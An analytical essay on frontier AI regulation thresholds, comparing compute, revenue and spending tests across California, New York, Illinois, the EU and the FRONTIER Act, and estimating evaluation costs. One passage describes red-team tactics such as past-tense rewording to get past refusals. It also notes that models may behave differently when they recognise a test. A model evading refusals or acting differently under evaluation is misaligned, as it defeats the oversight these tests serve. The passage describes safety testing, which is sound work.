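# Should frontier AI rules bind only large developers? The arguments from resources and from information

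## The argument for regulating only large developers

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, surveys the statutes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Congress is considering several competing proposals, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts. Many of these laws and proposals put most of the testing, reporting and auditing work on a few large companies and require less, or nothing, of everyone else. Supporters usually argue that the large companies can afford the work and know the most about the models.

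### Frontier models, compute and thresholds

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from writing prose to writing software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten.

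A developer makes such a model by training it. Computers pass huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and shift those numbers slightly to reduce the model's mistakes. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The figures are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that one Nvidia A100, a specialised AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of those chips would therefore need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations, and about a year to reach 10^26.

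The same authors estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about 7 million dollars, and for 10^26 about 70 million. Their estimate leaves out salaries and the experiments that come before the final run. With data and staff included, a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than a hundred experts helped produce.

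Laws use thresholds to decide which developers they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. American banking law, for example, applies more scrutiny to banks with 250 billion dollars or more in assets. In AI, a model-based threshold uses a property of the model, such as its training compute, while an entity-based threshold uses a property of the organisation, such as its revenue or research spending. A large developer is a company that builds frontier models and exceeds a size threshold, such as 500 million dollars in annual revenue. A small developer is a company, university or project that builds AI models but falls below that threshold.

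Rules measure compute or revenue rather than danger itself partly because of timing. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, but they plan and budget the compute beforehand. With a compute threshold, a company and its regulator can therefore know in advance that a rule will apply.

### What a company does when it evaluates a model

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, and testing how well its safeguards hold. For example, a company that has finished the main training run of a new model might test whether the model could help a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon.

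The staff might begin with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions, here on biology and laboratory method. A high score is a warning but proves little, because answering exam questions is different from guiding a beginner through weeks of practical work. So the company also assembles a red team, a group that includes biologists and acts as an attacker would. They first ask the model for help directly. If the model refuses, they try again with a pretext or different wording. Researchers have got past some models' refusals just by putting the request in the past tense. The testers may also train the model a little further on the subject, since testing it as it stands can miss abilities that a determined user would bring out. Then they attack the safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers.

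Finally, the company has to decide whether to release the model and with what protections, and the tests may not give a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. A clean result doesn't prove much either, because red teams with little time or limited access miss things, and models have become better at telling a test from ordinary use and may behave differently when they recognize one.

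The developer's own staff choose the tests, see the failures and decide what to publish. An independent evaluator can repeat this work only as far as the developer grants access.

### The argument and its missing premise

In its shortest form the argument takes half a sentence. Frontier training consumes scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so governments can see which companies are scaling up and concentrate on those. That keeps regulatory burdens "on big companies that can best bear them", as Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts it. Caputo is reporting the reasoning of Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, who recommend that rules based on computing power leave small-scale computing alone. With the point about knowledge added, the argument runs:

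1. Large developers can bear the cost of testing their models, reporting on them and submitting to audit.
2. Large developers control the information that anyone would need in order to judge the risk.
3. So the duties of testing, reporting and audit should fall on large developers.

The argument from cost is that the same compliance expense takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's. Suppose a round of evaluation has a fixed cost of one million dollars, whatever the size of the firm. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of 500 million dollars, but half of revenue for a start-up with two million. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that for frontier training, an organisation's capacity to undergo scrutiny probably rises with its resources, and that compliance would cost a small fraction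 of what the model cost to develop. Showing that large developers can pay does not establish that they ought to, and the argument as usually stated does not address the difference.

The argument from information rests on an information asymmetry, in which developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Outsiders cannot easily find it out themselves, since repeating a training run would cost them what it cost the company. Some of the most capable systems are never released. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the public now relies on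 large developers to understand the risks of cutting-edge AI. They concede that this may be disturbing, and they expect it to continue even if the law becomes strict and outside testing grows.

The arguments from resources and from information are both plausible, but even together they do not single out large AI developers. An oil company could pay for AI audits more easily than most AI laboratories can, yet nobody proposes that it should. A three-person start-up knows things about its own model that no regulator knows, so this information gap exists for developers of every size. Both arguments rely on a further premise, often unstated, that large developers also build the riskiest systems.

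The reason for regulating only large developers goes unsaid partly because training compute is a proxy for both risk and wealth. Heim and Koessler list six useful features of compute as a regulatory measure, including its correlation with risk and with cost. Cost in turn tracks the developer's capacity to carry a regulatory burden. A legislator who adopts a compute threshold therefore need not decide whether the companies above it have duties because their models are dangerous or because the companies are rich. That question makes no practical difference unless risk and wealth diverge, in which case it matters a great deal.

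A chain of correlations supports the missing premise. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its errors, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability makes a model more useful to malicious users. It also leads more people to depend on the model, so a failure does more harm. Each of these correlations is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves describe compute as a very crude proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and would mostly base the protections a developer must adopt on the results of that examination.

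Belfield defends the premise on the basis of cost. If spending on compute kept growing as it had, the largest training runs of 2030 would need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise. Regulating frontier training would then mean regulating only the very largest technology companies and their partners. Belfield adds that the case weakens if extra compute stops improving performance, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites make training cheaper. In a policy framework that would cover only the largest developers, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall. The premise therefore depends on the economics of a particular period, since a company's size does not in itself make its models dangerous.

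### Duties, heavier duties and exclusive duties

Even if we accept the premise about risk, the conclusion that duties "should fall on large developers" is ambiguous, and writers on the subject shift between its meanings.

The argument can mean that large developers should have duties. This modest claim leaves open who else should have them. A law that bound every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, would satisfy it.

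One version of the argument is that large developers should have heavier duties than others. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that fairness requirements should grow with the possible harm and with the resources of the organisation responsible. Similarly, California's *SB 53* (2025) places some duties on every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and further duties on those whose revenue also exceeds a threshold.

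Regulating only large developers can also mean that only they should have duties. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that transparency rules should apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models, with exemptions for small developers whose models carry little risk to national security or of catastrophic harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan also aim their proposed statute at large developers, with an illustrative threshold of one billion dollars a year in spending on AI research and development. They do not argue that such a statute should be the only law on AI. Even the strictest "large only" proposal concerns special duties about severe risks, and criminal law, copyright and liability for damage would still apply to everyone.

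A company of ten people with almost no revenue might train a frontier model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If all developers have the same duties, this company must test and report like the rest. If all developers have duties but large ones have heavier duties, it must still do something, perhaps notify the authorities of a serious incident. If only large developers have duties, it owes the regulator nothing under the frontier statute until the legislature changes the law.

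The arguments from resources and from information give some support to heavier duties for large developers, because wealth comes in degrees and so can obligations. They do not show that the rules should bind only large developers. A company that cannot pay for a full audit might still be able to publish two pages on the tests it ran, and it might know things about its models that are worth reporting. To justify exempting small developers entirely, a supporter has to add a claim about small developers.

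Anthropic also argues in its proposal that small developers' models carry little risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators and regulators have little time and even less technical expertise, and that a law covering many companies would spread both thin and discourage start-ups from experimenting. This second argument seems a stronger reason to regulate only large developers, since it could justify exempting small developers even if some posed a moderate risk, though not if the risk were severe. California's legislators evidently saw this difficulty. In their findings in SB 53, they aim to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but also warn that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The statute defines catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

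Some critics of this argument object that small developers can already build influential and potentially dangerous models, and Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Others object that rules written for large developers may still burden or shut out small developers and open-weight projects (those that let anyone download, run and modify a trained model). The investor David Sacks warned that start-ups will eventually cross the compute threshold, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility that developers unable to undergo even a light audit will give up on launching a product.

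## How laws separate large developers from small ones

Sacks's complaint that start-ups will one day cross a compute threshold is strongest against a law that measures only compute. A law can also measure the company's size, so that a start-up that trains a very large model is covered but has only a few duties. California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to determine whether a developer is covered and revenue to determine how extensive its duties are. The European Union bases its rules on the model and ignores revenue, while the leading bill in Congress adds a test of how much a company spends on AI.

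### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Critics pointed out that as computing got cheaper, this threshold would eventually cover models far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that legislators responded by adding a requirement that the computing also cost at least $100 million. The developer of a model above both thresholds would have had to submit a plan for testing it and for reducing the risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harm, and the attorney general could have sought damages if it failed to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

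The condition in dollars would probably have mattered more than the one in operations. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of 70 million dollars for 10^26 operations, a developer would have reached 100 million dollars only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing halved, that figure would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold in dollars therefore corresponds to more compute. This protects small developers but also exempts models that use more compute every year.

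SB 1047 had no test of the company's size. The California Legislature added one in SB 53, which Newsom approved on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The compute threshold is again 10^26 operations, the same figure President Biden used in his executive order on AI, since rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). Anyone who has trained a model above this threshold, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from 100 million dollars during the bill's passage.

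Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, this is a modest document that gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that most of the other obligations apply only to large developers. The most demanding is to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company manages catastrophic risk.

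New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, used a different test. It applied only to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on computing for frontier models. It also counted some cheaper models as frontier models if a developer had made them by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. It exempted universities doing academic research. An amendment in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's combination of 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars of revenue, so a company that spends heavily on training but sells nothing no longer counts as a large developer. DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires audits.

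Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act uses the same two numbers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some duties, including the annual audit, begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois text shows in detail what each tier of developer owes. All frontier developers must:

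- publish a basic transparency report before or when they deploy a model;
- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury;
- refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- leave employees who work on such incidents free to report dangers.

A large frontier developer must do all of this and more. It must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. In its transparency reports, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must also file a yearly disclosure of who owns it, run an anonymous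 channel for employees' concerns and hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance.

The Illinois act separates large developers from small ones more sharply in its penalties than in its duties. Its main penalty clause, which sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, covers only large frontier developers. A small frontier developer that neglects its transparency or reporting duties, for example by failing to report an incident, still breaks the law, but this clause sets no fine for it.

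Other states have considered the same formula, including Utah, whose HB 286 combined 10^26 operations with $500 million in revenue. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to meet some duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of its training data. It adds further duties for models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the provider's revenue. The law presumes that these models have "high-impact capabilities" and so pose systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report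 serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

The provider can rebut this presumption when it notifies the European Commission that its model has crossed the compute threshold. It may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a scientific panel can alert it to such models. Bommasani and colleagues list the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the size of the data set, the results of capability evaluations and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

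The American state laws have no such procedure. Under the Illinois definition, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the act and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 is inside, regardless of how dangerous either is. This gives developers certainty, and the state needs no experts to decide who is covered. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter, followed by closer examination. The European rules are nearer to this, but they require a regulator able to do that examination.

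### Proposals that count spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the test on a developer's spending rather than on its models. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than one billion dollars on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending would bring a new laboratory under the law before its first year of spending at that level was over. They suggest that legislators could also count only spending on compute, or combine several conditions.

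Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal would have covered any developer whose revenue exceeded roughly $100 million a year or whose research and capital spending exceeded roughly $1 billion. The company's June 2026 framework would still cover only the largest developers. Its draft bill, the AEGIS Act, keeps a compute threshold, the feature that Sacks attacked.

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It has three tiers:

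1. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
2. A *large frontier developer* has also, over the past 36 months and together with its affiliates, taken more than 50 million dollars in revenue and spent at least one billion on AI development.
3. A *very large frontier developer* has taken more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and spent at least 10 billion on AI development over the same period.

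Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below. Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Large developers would also publish a framework, register with the Department of Commerce and undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to check that they follow their own frameworks and continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, roughly five companies would be in this top tier.

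Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model from a developer in any of the three tiers, after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A frontier developer with no revenue would therefore be exempt from the audit but could still be ordered to stop.

The sponsors chose spending deliberately. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin argues that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research keeps start-ups out. But the bill counts spending on security and evaluation as AI-related development expenditure, so a company that tests its models more thoroughly moves slightly closer to the heavier tiers. At a threshold of one billion dollars, this will seldom change a company's tier,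 but a drafter could easily exclude those items.

None of this is law as of December 2026. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Then the Democrats won the House in the midterm elections. By 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Any bill Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

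The sponsors' dispute also affects the state thresholds. The July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office says it targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. Her outline of 19 November would instead let more protective state laws stand, though she has not released the full text, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The July text would apply one set of tiers nationwide, whereas under Trahan's outline a company could count as large under Illinois law but small under federal law.

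### Four developers under each test

To illustrate the differences, suppose four developers all supply models to customers in the three states and in Europe.

- **The incumbent** has revenue of 40 billion dollars a year and spends 10 billion a year on AI. It has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations.
- **The laboratory** has raised several billion dollars from investors, none of whom controls it. It spent 1.2 billion last year, gives its model away and has no revenue. Training took 2 × 10^26 operations, which cost about 140 million dollars.
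- **The start-up** has revenue of 20 million dollars. It took a model that another company had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it, that is, trained it a little further for a special purpose. This took 10^23 operations and cost under 100,000 dollars.
- **The university** is private and has an income of 6 billion dollars, mostly from its hospital and from tuition. It used a public supercomputer to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations.

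| Test | Incumbent | Laboratory | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed): 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Full duties | Full duties | None | None |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025: over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Full duties | Full duties | None | None |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315: 10^26 operations, more duties above $500 million of revenue | Heavier duties | Basic duties | Unclear: basic duties or none | None |
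| EU AI Act: 10^25 operations, rebuttable | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | No systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion a year on AI research | Full duties | Full duties | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: 10^26 operations, then revenue and AI spending | Top tier | Basic duties | Unclear: basic duties or none | None |

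Every test gives the incumbent its heaviest duties, and the tests differ mostly on how they treat the laboratory. Those in SB 1047, the first RAISE Act, and Ball and Ramakrishnan measure spending, and the laboratory spends a lot. The three state laws use revenue instead, so they place the laboratory in the same tier as a firm a hundredth of its size that has trained an equally large model.

*Congress moves at tech pace* calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, and praises the FRONTIER Act for closing it. An earlier House draft used revenue alone, so a rich laboratory with no sales would have had no duties. But the new bill closes the gap only partly. Such a laboratory would pass the bill's spending test of $1 billion but fail its revenue test of $50 million, and a large frontier developer must pass both. The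 laboratory would therefore have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need a framework or an audit. It would need both if passing either test were enough, as in Anthropic's 2025 proposal.

The state laws add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* interprets this as potentially including major investors. Illinois defines an affiliate by control, so a small laboratory would normally still count as small if a technology giant held a minority stake in it. If the giant took control, the laboratory would immediately count as large, even with the same models, staff and budget.

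The start-up's position is uncertain because California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all add the compute used for any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. The drafters evidently wanted to stop developers from splitting one large run into two smaller ones. Read literally, though, the rule could make the start-up's fine-tuned model a frontier model, since its total is just over 2 × 10^26 operations, although the start-up contributed only a two-thousandth of that. The more natural reading is that a frontier developer must itself have used more compute than the threshold, but the wording is ambiguous. SB 1047 explicitly covered fine-tuning only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost at least 10 million dollars. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the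 original compute.

Bommasani and colleagues note in a footnote that legislators may want to give the original developer and a company that modifies its model different obligations. Under the state laws, a start-up that fine-tunes a model would at worst have to write a short report and disclose incidents, which is tolerable. The laws would be less tolerable for a mature company with $600 million in revenue that does the same fine-tuning, because read literally, they would require it to have a framework and an audit.

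The university falls outside the American laws only because it uses relatively little compute. If it trained its next model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, Illinois would treat it as a large frontier developer, because its income, including the hospital's, exceeds 500 million dollars. A state university with the same finances might fall outside the Illinois act, because the act defines a "person" in terms of nongovernmental organisations. The FRONTIER Act handles the first university's case better. That university would stay in the bottom tier because it spends far less than one billion dollars on AI.

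### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for leaving the model out of the test begins with SB 1047. The bill's drafters chose a threshold of 10^26 training operations to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, which they assumed would be larger. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models mainly because it had learned, through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks the longer it runs on a question. Part of its ability therefore comes from inference compute (the computing a model uses while it answers), which a training threshold does not count.

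Small models made the difficulty worse. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and a few months later o3-mini, which matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that either model crossed 10^26 operations. A company can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and nobody has shown that such a group is less dangerous than one large model.

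Their next objection concerns the counting itself. When legislators first adopted compute thresholds, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took roughly 99 per cent of the training budget. By 2025 later stages took perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, and observers expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute then has to answer:

- Does the total include the compute that another model used to generate synthetic training data?
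- If a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute that it uses in operation become training compute?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a cheaper successor, does the law cover the successor?

The state laws settle only a related question, by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. States could settle the remaining questions differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another. Companies would also have a reason to choose a counting method that keeps them just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to investigate companies' accounts of their training runs, with no gain in safety.

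Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against replacing the counting with direct tests for dangerous capabilities, at least for now. Researchers still disagree about how to measure such capabilities, and some may emerge in the middle of training, when they are hardest to assess. Testing could also create a perverse incentive, because a developer that comes under the law only when it discovers a dangerous capability is better off not looking for one. This is the paper's most persuasive point, since the laws exist largely to make companies look for these capabilities.

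Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that come from how a developer runs its business rather than from the properties of any model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government. It might fail to vet new employees, one of whom sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee that was meant to prevent such things. They compare AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a bank's failure can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a finished drug does not usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later.

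The comparison supports duties that cover the whole company, but it does not show that the law must select companies by their spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. A statute could apply to any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations and then regulate its security, governance and staff. They call this design a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 and the Illinois act partly follow it, but both remain tied to the model in one respect, as the o3-mini example shows. In Illinois, the published framework must apply to the developer's frontier models, so a small but highly capable model falls outside it even when a large company builds it.

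The choice also affects disclosure. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which is hard when companies constantly adjust, combine and extend the models they already have. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major capability or dangerous tendency it has found, and report separately before a decision that greatly raises the risk. Illinois's quarterly summaries on internal use resemble the regular reports in that proposal.

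The entity-based approach faces two objections. The first is that a company might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that each stays below the one-billion-dollar threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good reply to this. Courts and regulators already know how to treat such subsidiaries as a single company, for example with the tests of common control in banking law, and so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be easy to notice. The second objection is that models well behind the frontier may become able to help people make biological weapons. Their reply here is weaker. They argue that rules for the largest companies would still be necessary, but admit that they have no very good answer about everyone else.

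### Matching the test to the purpose

Bommasani and colleagues put the choice between model and company into a wider scheme. The California Report distinguishes four kinds of threshold and pairs each with an example from another field:

| What the threshold measures | Possible test in AI | Existing test elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace safety rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury records |
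| The cost of development | Computing used in training | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts of lead per million |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users |

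This scheme classifies training compute as a measure of cost, although most legal writing calls it a property of the model. The reclassification is useful because it makes clear that a compute threshold measures the resources used to train a model rather than the resulting model's capabilities.

The report mainly advises basing the threshold on the purpose of the rule. A legislator who wants to encourage start-ups can reasonably exempt firms by headcount or revenue. If the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability, the threshold should depend on evaluations of that capability. If the aim is to prevent large-scale disruption, it should depend on how widely people use the model.

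The $500 million line in the state laws serves only the first of the three aims in this advice. It identifies companies that can afford a framework and an audit. The laws therefore rely on the compute line alone to identify dangerous models. The report concludes that compute should not be used alone for this purpose, because text and image models use very different amounts, better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and compute doesn't measure how many people will use a model.

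Three practical considerations can justify a departure from the ideal match: when the quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute has the advantage on timing. A developer learns the number of users, for example, only after release, which is too late for a rule about the choice of training data. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the need for outside checks with an earlier AI law in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered and resulted in widespread "null compliance". Cloud providers can in principle confirm how much compute a customer used. Revenue appears in company accounts, though private companies often keep theirs confidential. Spending on "AI research" is more open to dispute than compute or revenue.

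The report also warns against general-purpose measures of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had relatively few employees when it appeared in June 2025. A test of size alone would also cover enormous firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The state laws avoid this second problem by also requiring 10^26 training operations, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under them until it trains a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid it by counting only AI spending. Neither solution covers a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

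Because any of these measures may stop working, Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to provide a way to change the numbers and, if necessary, replace the measure itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), but the legislature has to enact them. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold and add new indicators. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would review the figures at least every two years but could only raise them. The department would have to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and take account of more efficient algorithms. If those algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

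## What evaluation costs and who pays for it

A revenue threshold of 500 million dollars makes sense only if the work required of companies above it is expensive enough to hurt a smaller company. The state laws include no estimate of what that work costs. Evaluators have published detailed figures for computing costs and a few for human testers, but figures for laboratory studies, audits and legal work are scarce.

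### Computing

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the institute's hardest hacking test so far. Each model started without a login, on a computer that could reach the network, and had to obtain an administrator's password in scrambled form. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost 429 dollars.

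One run cost 168 dollars, but an evaluation programme costs far more. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model made 12 attempts, so the whole series took roughly 2,000 dollars of computing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI had first spent five months designing, building and securing the network. If that work occupied five engineers at 200,000 dollars a year each (a guess, for illustration), their time cost about 417,000 dollars, or about 200 times the cost of the runs. Both models then solved the test in every run they completed, so AISI will need a harder one for their successors.

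AISI also switched off the models' safeguards for these runs, included no human defenders, and did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A developer would need separate experiments to study each of these, and more for biology.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for a wider range of tests. Most of these tests involve agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser.

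| Test | What the model has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle an airline's customer-service requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that require several tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine benchmarks, with nine models | About $40,000 |

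These benchmarks mostly measure general ability. MLE-Bench and PaperBench also bear on whether AI can automate research and development, one of the four risks that Anthropic would require large developers to test for.

The cost of a run varies so much partly because models differ in price. A million input tokens (fragments of text) cost 15 dollars with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The software that guides a model through the task can also multiply the cost by ten. Computing is therefore not strictly a fixed cost, and a small developer with a cheap model pays less for each run.

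A single run is weak evidence, however, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60 per cent in single runs to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about 320,000 dollars, and running PaperBench eight times would cost 76,000 dollars.

Researchers have cut the computing needed for some fixed-question benchmarks by a factor of 100 or more while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the best available method cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Safety evaluators also need to know how much a model can do at its best, which a ranking does not show. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An evaluator who limits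 computing to save money may therefore conclude that a model is weaker, and so safer, than it is. AISI has released a tool that saves money with less risk by ending a series of runs once the estimate is precise enough.

In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier said that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier added that the same capabilities soon become much cheaper to run. A regulator could save money by waiting for prices to fall, but by then many more people could afford to use the capabilities.

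### People, laboratories and containment

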